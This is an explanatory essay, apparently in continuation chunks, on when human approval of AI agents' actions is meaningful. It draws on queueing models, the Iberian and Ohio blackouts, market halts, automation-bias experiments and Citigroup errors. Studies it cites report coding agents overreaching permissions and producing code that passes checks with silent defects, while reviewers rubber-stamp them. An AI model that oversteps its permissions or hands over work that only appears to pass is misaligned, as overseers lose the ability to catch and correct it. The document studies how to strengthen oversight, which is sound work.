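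In the 30-minute row, approval is possible but time is tight. NERC allows at most 30 minutes to correct a breach that could make the grid unstable or set off cascading outages, and less for some limits. Opening a breaker takes about a minute, so the operator can use most of the half-hour. If the remedy is a gas turbine that takes 20 minutes to start, only ten minutes remain for everything else.

### The queue in front of the reviewer

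The wait in the queue is hard to judge by intuition because it grows much faster than the workload. Suppose a reviewer needs an average of 4 minutes per case and so can handle 15 an hour. Analysts at the California grid operator work at close to that pace, spending about 40 hours on some 700 outage requests.

If a request arrived exactly every five minutes and each took exactly four, nobody would ever wait. Real requests arrive irregularly, and some take much longer than others. The standard model of this situation, called M/M/1, has one reviewer, random and independent arrivals, and random review times. The average time from arrival to decision is

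$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where $\mu$ is the number of cases the reviewer can handle per hour and $\lambda$ the number that arrive. With 12 arrivals an hour, $W$ is a third of an hour, or 20 minutes. With 14, it is a full hour. At 15 or more, the model has no stable average, and the backlog keeps growing for as long as that rate lasts.

Many decisions can also be late even when the average decision time is short enough. If the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, the chance that a decision takes longer than $t$ is $e^{-(\mu-\lambda)t}$. In the earlier example, harm would occur after 20 minutes and the fallback took five, so the reviewer had 15 minutes.

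| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision | Decisions later than 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 5 minutes | 5% |
| 6 | 40% | 7 minutes | 11% |
| 9 | 60% | 10 minutes | 22% |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 47% |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes | 78% |

To answer 95% of requests on time, the reviewer can take only three an hour, which leaves 48 minutes with nothing to review. A manager would be tempted to fill that time. Other work is fine if it is easy to interrupt, but more approval requests would bring the delays back.

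More uniform review times help somewhat. If every review took exactly 4 minutes, the average time to a decision at 12 cases an hour would fall from 20 minutes to 12. A second reviewer who shares the queue helps far more, bringing the average below 5 minutes. Under dual control, though, both people have to review every case, so the second reviewer doesn't shorten the queue.

The model's least realistic assumption is that requests arrive independently. A storm that damages one line tends to overload others, and the grid agent may then make five proposals within a minute. If the same 12 requests an hour arrive in groups of five at random times, the average time to a decision triples to an hour. In general, groups of $b$ multiply the average time by $(b+1)/2$. These bursts tend to come when the time to harm is shortest.

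A decision on one case also affects related cases. Once the operator approves the first switching action, power flows shift, and the other four proposals may rest on outdated measurements. It would be better for the gate to present the five as a single plan, and to order separate requests by how soon harm could occur rather than by when they arrived.

A fraudster could create a burst of requests on purpose. Thirty routine invoices sent at 2 p.m. would take one treasury officer two hours to review, so some would still be waiting at the 3 p.m. deadline. This is another reason to keep unanswered payments in the company's account.

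### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Two blackouts show which terms of the condition can fail in practice. AI caused neither of them.

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the collapse as the first blackout in Europe driven by excessive voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the flow that moves back and forth between equipment without delivering energy. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage. Many power stations can do this, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when voltage is high.

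The final cascade in the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was far too fast for human approval. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, followed by 928 megawatts across several provinces within about two seconds. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. At 12:33:19 the peninsula began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:24 the system collapsed, according to Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN (2026), and grid operator Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025).

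The collapse came 27 seconds after the first large loss and eight seconds after the losses in Badajoz. Voltage had started climbing at 12:32:00, so even an operator who understood the danger immediately would have had less than a minute and a half to act.

The automatic controls were fast enough, but they were designed for a different emergency. As frequency fell, they disconnected customers to restore the balance between generation and load. Red Eléctrica explains that this raised the voltage further. *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), a summary of the inquiry in the trade magazine POWER, reports that these defences worked as designed but could not stop the cascade.

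People did have decisions to make in the half-hour before. Power swung back and forth across the grid from 12:03 and again from 12:19. To calm these oscillations, Red Eléctrica's operators reduced exports, put more lines into service, and switched a direct-current link with France to constant power. The measures worked, but they also raised voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to do so. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because voltage had been low during the oscillations.

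After 12:22, voltage began to rise and operators started reconnecting reactors. By 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service. According to ENTSO-E, operators could not connect the rest in time because they had to switch each reactor manually. They also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied (pv magazine, *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout*, 2026). The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so reconnecting the reactors faster during those ten minutes looks like the best missed opportunity.

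But that is much easier to see afterwards. At 12:30 the voltage was rising but still within Spain's limits, and minutes earlier it had been too low. A reviewer asked to approve connecting every remaining reactor might reasonably have refused.

Another decision came too late because of the time needed to carry it out. Sometime after 12:22, the control centre decided to start a gas-fired power station in Andalusia to help control voltage, but the station needed an hour and a half to start. To have it running when the Granada transformer tripped, someone would have had to order it by about 11:03. Red Eléctrica found a possible warning in the morning's records, but it came between 11:04 and 11:09, just after the order would have been due. Voltage rose by about 30 kilovolts at some substations, and railway transformers at two of them tripped.

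Red Eléctrica, an interested party, puts much of the blame on generators that absorbed too little reactive power or disconnected too early. The panel also found both faults, but it listed others that had more to do with the operator or the rules, such as the manually operated reactors and Spain's upper voltage limit of 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. The panel declined to assign responsibility.

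T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel concluded there was very little time to act because the causes unfolded within seconds. That is true of the last minute, but the decisions to leave the reactors on manual control and to allow voltage up to 435 kilovolts were made well before that day, and people could have reviewed them without hurrying.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had much more time before the blackout of August 2003, but they did not know anything was wrong. The alarm program in their control room had failed. They received no new alarms after 14:14, and more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the failure, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004).

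Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the company's high-voltage lines touched trees and went out of service. The operators did not know this and "took no action" that might have contained the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. At about 16:06 another overloaded line disconnected, and a cascade began that nobody could stop. Within minutes, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The two governments' joint inquiry concluded that the blackout could have been prevented (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004)).

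The operators had about an hour from the loss of the first line and 25 minutes from the loss of the third. That was enough time to order utilities to cut off some customers and relieve the remaining lines, but the time to notice, the first term of the condition, used up all of it. Extra reviewers or a faster approval screen would not have helped, because everyone would have been relying on the same silent alarms.

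An approval gate can fail in the same way. If the connection between the grid agent and the gate breaks, the operator sees an empty queue, just as they would if no actions needed approval. The gate should therefore receive a test message every minute or so, and a separate alarm should sound if one doesn't arrive. The operator should also warn neighbouring operators. NERC found that no specific procedure required FirstEnergy to tell the regional coordinator that it had lost a critical control-room function, though a warning would have put others on alert.

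### Pausing a market

An exchange can pause trading while people work out what is happening, which nobody can do with a grid. The best-known example of a trading pause comes from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

The joint inquiry by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published that September, found that one investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program based its selling rate on recent trading volume, without regard to price or time. At 2:45:28 p.m., after prices had fallen sharply, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

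The five-second pause helped because it gave trading programs, and traders already at their screens, time to place new buy orders before the next sale. It was too short for anyone to review much or judge whether a sale made sense.

Many trading firms had their own pauses to give traders and risk managers time to assess the situation after a sharp price move. Each pause was sensible for the firm that used it, but when many firms stopped trading at once, buyers disappeared for individual shares, some of which traded for a cent. A firm that pauses its agent for human review can therefore make matters worse for everyone else.

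The price-band halts that American exchanges introduced after the crash apply to everyone trading a security. During most of the day, most large shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. That is long enough for a person to see that an agent has misread a headline and to cancel its orders.

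While trading is halted, owners can't sell and traders can't hedge, which hurts most when prices are moving for a good reason. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading in 471 shares and exchange-traded products a total of 1,278 times. So many halts made it hard to tell what a fund holding the shares was worth.

The prospect of a halt may also make people sell sooner. On 7 January 2016, Chinese shares fell by 5%, which stopped trading for 15 minutes. About a minute after trading resumed, the fall reached 7%, which ended trading for the day. The authorities suspended the halt system that night. Fear of being unable to sell is a plausible explanation for the further fall, but prices were already falling, so we can't tell from a single day how much the halts contributed.

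### Delaying payments and acting in stages

Delaying a payment is cheaper, since a day's interest on €2.4 million at 5% is about €330. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to investigate.

Treasury officers need to use the delay to phone the supplier. If they wait a day and then look at the same forged invoice again, they have only postponed the loss. A fixed waiting period for every changed account also helps against false urgency, because an officer can honestly tell an impatient caller that nobody can send the money today. The main drawback is that it holds up payments that really are urgent, such as margin calls, so those need a separate procedure set up in advance with the broker's account details.

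With staged execution, the agent carries out part of an action and a person checks the result before it continues. The grid agent could raise its battery's discharge to 60 megawatts in six steps of 10, five minutes apart, so a mistake would involve only 10 megawatts before the first check. But the battery would take 25 minutes to reach full output, which is too late for a line that fails after 20 minutes. Some actions can't be split into steps, such as opening a breaker, which is either open or closed.

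For a payment, the company could send €1,000 to the new account, call the supplier on a number already on file, and send the rest once the supplier confirms receipt.

Doing an action in stages is useful only if the early stages reveal the problem. In Spain, the cuts in exports raised voltage gradually as power stations moved to their new schedules, and at 12:30 the readings were still within limits. A reviewer who checked a minute after each cut would have seen little cause for concern. The interval between stages therefore has to be long enough for the effect to appear and for the reviewer to assess it.

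### Approving a plan or range in advance

Reviewers can also approve a plan in advance, such as which customers to disconnect first if frequency falls, or a range, such as battery changes of up to 10 megawatts by the grid agent. This reduces the queue and decision terms of the time condition to almost zero during the emergency. However, engineers have to study many situations that will never occur, and a cautious range will sometimes prevent the agent from taking a larger action that would have been fine.

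A more serious objection is that people can't approve a response to a situation they haven't thought of, and the worst emergencies are often ones nobody thought of. For example, Spanish operators used measures against the oscillations that Red Eléctrica had agreed beforehand with RTE, the French grid operator. Red Eléctrica (2025) pointed out in a press release that one of these, switching the direct-current link to constant power, had proved highly effective over the years. It worked again that day, as did the other measures, but together they raised voltage on a grid with too little ability to lower it.

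How much this mattered is open to debate. Janusz Bialek, a power engineer at Imperial College London, says the direct cause of the blackout was overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability (Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*). *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, counts the pre-defined actions among the complications. The panel was more cautious. According to POWER, it found that the oscillations did not directly cause the blackout but did shape the conditions in which it happened.

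Attaching conditions to the plan would help only if they covered the right quantity. If the plan had been valid only while voltage was below 420 kilovolts, it would still have allowed every measure, because voltage was below that level during both oscillations. A more useful condition would have required enough reactors and power stations to be ready to lower the voltage once the oscillations stopped. Someone would have had to think of that condition before April 2025, which is harder than writing it now.

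Fresh approval at the time might not have gone better. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, listed four ways operators could respond to such oscillations. They could change the output of power stations, trade against the scheduled flows, switch the link to constant power, and put lines back into service. Red Eléctrica's operators did much the same. A knowledgeable reviewer with five minutes would probably have approved those measures, so the objection also applies to hurried approval.

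People can limit in advance how far an agent may go with a plan. For instance, an approval could cover one use of the plan within an hour and require a person to look at the whole grid before a second. In Spain, the second round of measures began about a quarter of an hour after the first, so this rule would at least have prompted someone to ask what the first round had done to voltage. It would also have delayed the response to the second oscillation, and that delay could have been dangerous, so the operators would still have needed a fallback for that case.

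Sharma and Pursiainen propose a similar arrangement for crises, in which people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and the AI acts only within them. The limits will suffer from the same lack of foresight as any other plan unless people can revise them during the crisis, and nobody has time to do that in a cascade that lasts 27 seconds.

After a grid collapses, operators can again take minutes to make a decision. Restoring Spain's transmission system took until about 4 a.m. the next day. POWER reports that attempts to restart the grid from local power stations failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Every hour without electricity did harm, but a person could check each reconnection before it went ahead and change the plan when a restart failed.

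## When a human review is meaningful

The operators who restored Spain's grid had time to consider each reconnection, but having time doesn't guarantee a useful review. A treasury officer with plenty of time can still approve a forged invoice after a glance, and the approval gate's log will look much the same as if the officer had spent an hour checking it.

### Six conditions and a test

A review is meaningful when a harmful proposal would probably get a different answer from a sound one. That depends on six conditions.

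| Condition | What the reviewer needs | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Evidence that would look different if the proposal were wrong | The operator sees the grid agent's summary but not the live breaker positions |
| Competence | The knowledge and recent practice to interpret that evidence | A new operator can't tell which result in a power-flow study is alarming |
| Time | Enough minutes to examine the proposal before the deadline | Thirty invoices arrive at 2 p.m. |
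| Authority | The power to reject, and to have the rejection stand | The head of treasury routinely releases payments that the officer has refused |
| Incentive to object | No penalty for a reasonable rejection | The officer's bonus depends on paying suppliers quickly |
| Independence | Sources and judgement that don't come from the proposer | The officer who asked for the payment also approves it |

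Meeting one condition well can't make up for failing another. An officer who spots the changed account number but can't stop the payment protects the company no better than one who never looked. A clearer approval screen won't help much if officers get a reprimand for every late payment.

The six conditions can be tested together by asking whether the decision would have been different if the proposal had been wrong. For a single review, this means asking which of the things the reviewer checked would have looked different. Suppose the officer compared the €2.4 million payment with the invoice and read the treasury agent's reasons. That review fails the test, because everything on the screen would look the same whether the supplier or a fraudster had sent the email. Calling the supplier on a number already on file passes, because a supplier that hadn't changed banks would say so.

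Over many reviews, the test becomes a number. Let $d$ be the share of harmful proposals that reviewers stop and $f$ the share of sound ones they reject, as in the rule for choosing which actions need approval. Then

$$J = d - f$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. A reviewer who approves everything, rejects everything, or rejects one in ten proposals at random scores zero.

Whether a human review is meaningful depends on the kind of error. An officer approving a payment might always notice an extra zero in the amount but never a changed account number. A company therefore has to assess its reviews separately for each kind of error it is worried about.

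### Meaningful, correct and documented

A meaningful review can still reach the wrong answer. Suppose the officer phones the supplier, and an employee there who is working with the fraudster confirms the new account. The call would have exposed most frauds, but the company still loses its money. Conversely, a reviewer who approves everything without looking will usually be correct, because most proposals are sound.

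An approval log can show that someone with the right login clicked "approve", but not that the person would ever have rejected an action. Asking the reviewer afterwards isn't reliable either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had not been there.

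### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who meets all six conditions may approve a proposal without examining it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong instruction despite contradictory evidence or without checking that evidence. Approving an agent's harmful proposal is usually a commission error.

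The classic demonstration is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's *Automation*, the final report to NASA on this research, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction six times. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

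| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |

The aid improved performance overall, but students who had it missed more than 13 times as many of the events it failed to announce as students without it. On average, they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Yet all but one followed at least one of its wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

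In a further experiment with 144 students, having a second person watch the same screen made no significant difference. Students taught about the two errors and how to avoid them still followed many wrong instructions, on average 2.59 out of six instead of 3.84.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls automation bias weak when people don't consult contrary evidence that is easy to find, and strong when they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The difference matters because making the evidence more prominent could help an officer who hasn't noticed that a supplier's account is now in another country, but it won't help one who has noticed and assumes that the agent must have a good reason.

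Experience gives people only limited protection against automation bias. In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that this bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), for example, wrong suggestions from software made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience.

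Holding people accountable doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the airline study, imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but Mosier and colleagues found this link only after the experiment, and it may just mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

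### Alarms and fading skills

A reviewer in a control room also has other demands on their attention. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion in July 1994, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can diagnose a fault while alarms arrive at that rate, and a major disturbance on a grid can set off even more. If most alarms need no action, operators may learn to silence them before thinking about them. They could treat an approval request the same way if it looks like another alarm.

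A reviewer's competence can fade because the agent does the work that used to maintain it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks that are too hard to automate. As *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the problem, people then become supervisors and lose the experience they need to step in when the automation fails.

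If the grid agent drafts every switching plan for five years, an operator hired in that time may have reviewed thousands of plans and written none. When the agent fails, that operator will have to write one for a grid in an unusual state. The reviews would probably get worse well before then, because operators learn to recognize an odd plan partly by making plans. One of the 12 regular users of generative AI interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues had a similar worry, saying that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything.

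### People supervising AI agents

Most experiments with people supervising AI agents use office or programming tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code that passed its checks but had a silent defect. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were very confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, while others saw evidence of it but misread it.

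A generic check fails the counterfactual test because its result would be the same whether or not the code was wrong, even though the person running it may feel careful.

Showing reviewers an agent's steps as well as its result isn't enough to ensure that they catch its errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers can't reliably catch errors from outputs alone and need to supervise the work as it happens. But in three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who read a list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. People using a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. That could weaken an approval gate, since a more confident reviewer has less reason to ask for help.

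People approve actions that go beyond what an agent should do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve each of an agent's actions let through 96 of the 238 that overreached (40%).

Anthropic's Claude Code traditionally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

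The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, which is approving proposals without an examination that could change the decision. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Reviewers have to be tested with harmful requests to find out whether they would stop them.

Anthropic ran this test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Since users reject 3% of ordinary requests, $J$ would be about 0.11, though the two rates come from different groups of people.

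These figures warrant some caution. Anthropic was promoting an automatic check to replace most of these approvals. Its testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than the same people as they tired. Still, one would expect such a fall if people who see dozens of sound requests in a row learn to approve the next one.

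Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, perhaps because they can judge a plan by what they want, whereas to judge a command they have to predict what it will do. Even with the automatic check available, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

A low rejection rate may also hide a change in how people supervise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving every action is "already showing strain". It also cites evidence from Anthropic that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. Some may be saving their attention for moments they think matter. That can work for software, where people can often undo a mistake, but it is too late to interrupt an agent that has already sent €2.4 million.

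### From the laboratory to the control room

None of these experiments tested grid operators or treasury officers reviewing an AI agent's proposals, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how often such people would miss an error. There are reasons to expect professionals to do better. Grid operators train for weeks every year and know that a mistake could black out a city. Requiring approval only for high-impact actions would also interrupt reviewers far less often than a coding agent interrupts its users.

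Other differences, though, suggest that grid operators would catch fewer errors than the people in these studies. Skitka's aid failed to announce 6% of events, while a good grid agent might make a dangerous proposal only once in several thousand. Anthropic's dangerous commands were obvious, but a switching plan can look ordinary and still overload a line two substations away. Operators can't safely test a plan on the live grid the way a programmer can run code to see what happens. A control-room shift also lasts much longer than a one-hour laboratory session.

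Reviewers in energy and finance probably also pay less attention to whatever the machine usually handles well, and their confidence is probably a poor indicator of whether they would catch an error. The evidence applies more directly to a bank's back office, where the work is often comparing figures on a screen, than to a control room.

### How rare errors teach people to approve

A reviewer's experience on the job can make approval seem sensible even if the reviewer starts out attentive. Suppose that 1 proposal in 1,000 is harmful, and that reviewers catch 70% of the harmful ones and wrongly reject 2% of the sound ones. Out of 100,000 proposals:

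| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Sound | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,068 | 97,932 | 100,000 |

With $p$ as the share of proposals that are harmful, the chance that a rejection is right is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{70}{2{,}068} \approx 3.4\%$$

These reviewers are fairly good, with a $J$ of 0.68, yet about 97% of their rejections are mistakes. Sound proposals outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces far more mistaken rejections than there are harmful proposals.

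For example, a treasury officer who reviews 40 payments a day, or about 10,000 a year, would wrongly reject about four a week and correctly reject about one every seven weeks. Each wrong rejection soon brings a complaint from a supplier or colleague, but a correct one may bring no response because a prevented fraud leaves little evidence. The officer would also approve three harmful payments a year, which may not be discovered for weeks. Nearly all the early feedback therefore encourages the officer to object less.

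Managers can make this worse by rewarding accuracy. The reviewers in the table make the right decision 98.0% of the time. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and works much faster, but prevents no losses. If each harmful payment costs €100,000 and each wrongful rejection costs €500, the reviewers in the table prevent €7 million of losses at a cost of about €1 million in wrongful rejections.

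Suppose the reviewers respond to complaints by becoming less suspicious. They now wrongly reject only 0.2% of sound proposals but catch only 40% of harmful ones. The share of their rejections that are correct rises from about 3% to 17%, so they appear to have improved. However, they now approve 60 harmful proposals instead of 30.

Requiring approval for fewer actions would help, provided the proposals no longer reviewed are mostly sound. If 1 in 50 of the remaining proposals were harmful, the original reviewers would be right in 42% of their rejections, so objecting would no longer feel like a mistake nearly every time.

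### Three mistakes at Citigroup

Three mistakes at the American bank Citigroup, none involving an AI agent, show what can happen when trained staff check real transactions.

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and had to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest, according to LexBlog. It sent them almost $900 million instead, most of it the bank's own money. The trial court found that one person entered the payment, another checked it, and a senior manager approved it. All three believed that changing one setting in the payment software would keep the loan's principal inside the bank, but they needed to change three. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount.

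Nobody involved in the Revlon payment was competent to review it, because none of them understood the settings. The warning also gave them too little information to discover their mistake. The two reviewers could reject the payment and were formally independent, but they shared the false belief of the person who had entered it. The trial court let lenders keep about $500 million. An appeal court overturned that ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), and Citibank settled with the ten remaining lenders in December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a running record of the case.

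In May 2022, a London trader who wanted to sell shares worth $58 million made an error that caused a flash crash. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order for $444 billion. A price feed was unavailable, so the program multiplied the quantity by −1 and displayed a value of −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

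At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), another British regulator, says 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which the trader could not override and which stopped $248 billion of the order. The trader overrode all the other warnings with one click, then clicked "OK" in a final window that showed the remaining total, about $196 billion. The first orders went out at 8:56:40, so the trader got past both windows in 40 seconds at most. Reading 711 warnings at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes.

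Later automatic controls blocked or suspended another $170 billion. The trader noticed a strange position at 9:07 and cancelled the order at 9:10, by which time Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Citigroup lost $48 million. A team covering for absent colleagues had received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none of them. While the market fell, the team called other desks and checked the news to find out why.

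In this case, the trader lacked reliable information because the value field was misleading and the useful warnings were buried among hundreds of others. The review was also not independent, since the trader who placed the order was the only person who reviewed it. The law firm Linklaters suggests that the design of the warnings may even have trained traders to override them. The FCA found that a hard limit on total order value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but the London desk had none.

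In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) traces the error to four small payments that a sanctions check had blocked. The bank cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so its technology team told an employee to enter them through a rarely used backup screen. The screen's amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't.

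A second official, assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next business day, also missed the error (Estrada, 2025, *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*). The first employee's error was probably a failure of competence, because the screen was unfamiliar. The official's mistake is harder to explain by a lack of competence, because nobody needs training to see that $81 trillion is too much. The official probably never read the amount. Incentive is a plausible explanation, since colleagues had already cleared these small payments and wanted them finished, but the press accounts don't establish the cause.

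A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the credit was posted. An error of €2.4 million would hardly have shown in those balances. Citigroup reversed the entry a few hours later. It told Estrada that a payment of that size could not have gone out, and that its preventive controls would have stopped any money from leaving the bank.

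## Improving review and adding a second checker

The official who checked the transaction missed Citigroup's mistaken $81 trillion credit, and an employee looking at the bank's balances caught it. A company can try to improve the official's kind of review, or add a second check of different information. Most of the evidence on improving review comes from laboratories, and a second check adds much less protection than it seems to if it fails on the same cases as the first.

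### Fewer cases, better chosen

People find rare things harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images, much as an airport screener does. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reducing the number of sound proposals sent to reviewers should therefore help them notice the harmful ones and give them more time for each proposal.

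Fraud teams already reserve human review for uncertain cases. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an online retailer whose model scores every purchase from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves purchases that score below 500, which are 82.1% of the total, and rejects those above 617. Analysts review the rest, of which about 15% are fraudulent.

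With this method, a fraud the model scores at 200 never reaches an analyst. The retailer partly covers this gap with fixed rules that send some purchases outside the band to review. In the treasury example, the rule that every changed account needs approval serves the same purpose. The company could also review a small random sample of the payments that its agent makes alone. This won't stop many bad payments, but it would show whether the selection is missing them.

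Some misses are slips by people who have got used to giving the same answer. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their previous response, though many remained in later experiments with harder images. An approval gate could hold an approved payment for a minute so that the officer can withdraw the approval, which has almost no downside.

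### What the reviewer sees, and when

If the grid agent proposes opening a breaker, its screen could show that this would lower the flow on one line from 96% to 80% of its limit but raise the flow on a neighbouring line from 70% to 91%. It could also show that discharging the battery at 40 megawatts would relieve the first line less but leave the neighbouring line at 75%. The operator could then question a specific prediction or choose the other option, instead of only accepting or refusing a single plan.

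There is very little evidence that this improves control-room decisions. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested a neural network that recommended ways to prevent overloads on a simulated grid. Their one participant, a domain expert, worked through seven scenarios with and without it. He was slower with the tool in four of them, and in one of the other three he remembered the answer. The tool identified substations by number, so he had to translate each recommendation into names. It also kept suggesting that he disconnect customers, although he solved every scenario without doing so. In two scenarios he disturbed the grid less with the tool, but even in those he trusted it less than the written procedures.

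Results from one participant can't show whether recommendations help operators in general. But developers can discover problems like the trouble with substation numbers in an afternoon with a real user, and in an emergency that trouble would have used up time an operator doesn't have.

Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think first, for instance by requiring an initial answer or making them wait for the AI's suggestion. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs but liked them least, so a company that chooses its approval screen by reviewers' preference may well choose the wrong one.

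Making reviewers record an answer before they see the AI's may simply make them more sceptical of everything it suggests. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, but they took no longer. The added scepticism could still be worthwhile for high-impact actions, where approving a bad action does far more harm than delaying a good one.

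Any question the reviewer answers before seeing the agent's output has to draw on evidence the agent didn't supply. For example, a treasury officer could type the last four digits of the supplier's account from the company's own file before the screen shows the agent's version. Asking "does this payment look right to you?" before showing the agent's reasons would add a step without checking the payment against independent evidence.

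### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

Experiments have repeatedly found that an AI system's explanations do not expose its mistakes, although developers often hope they will. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

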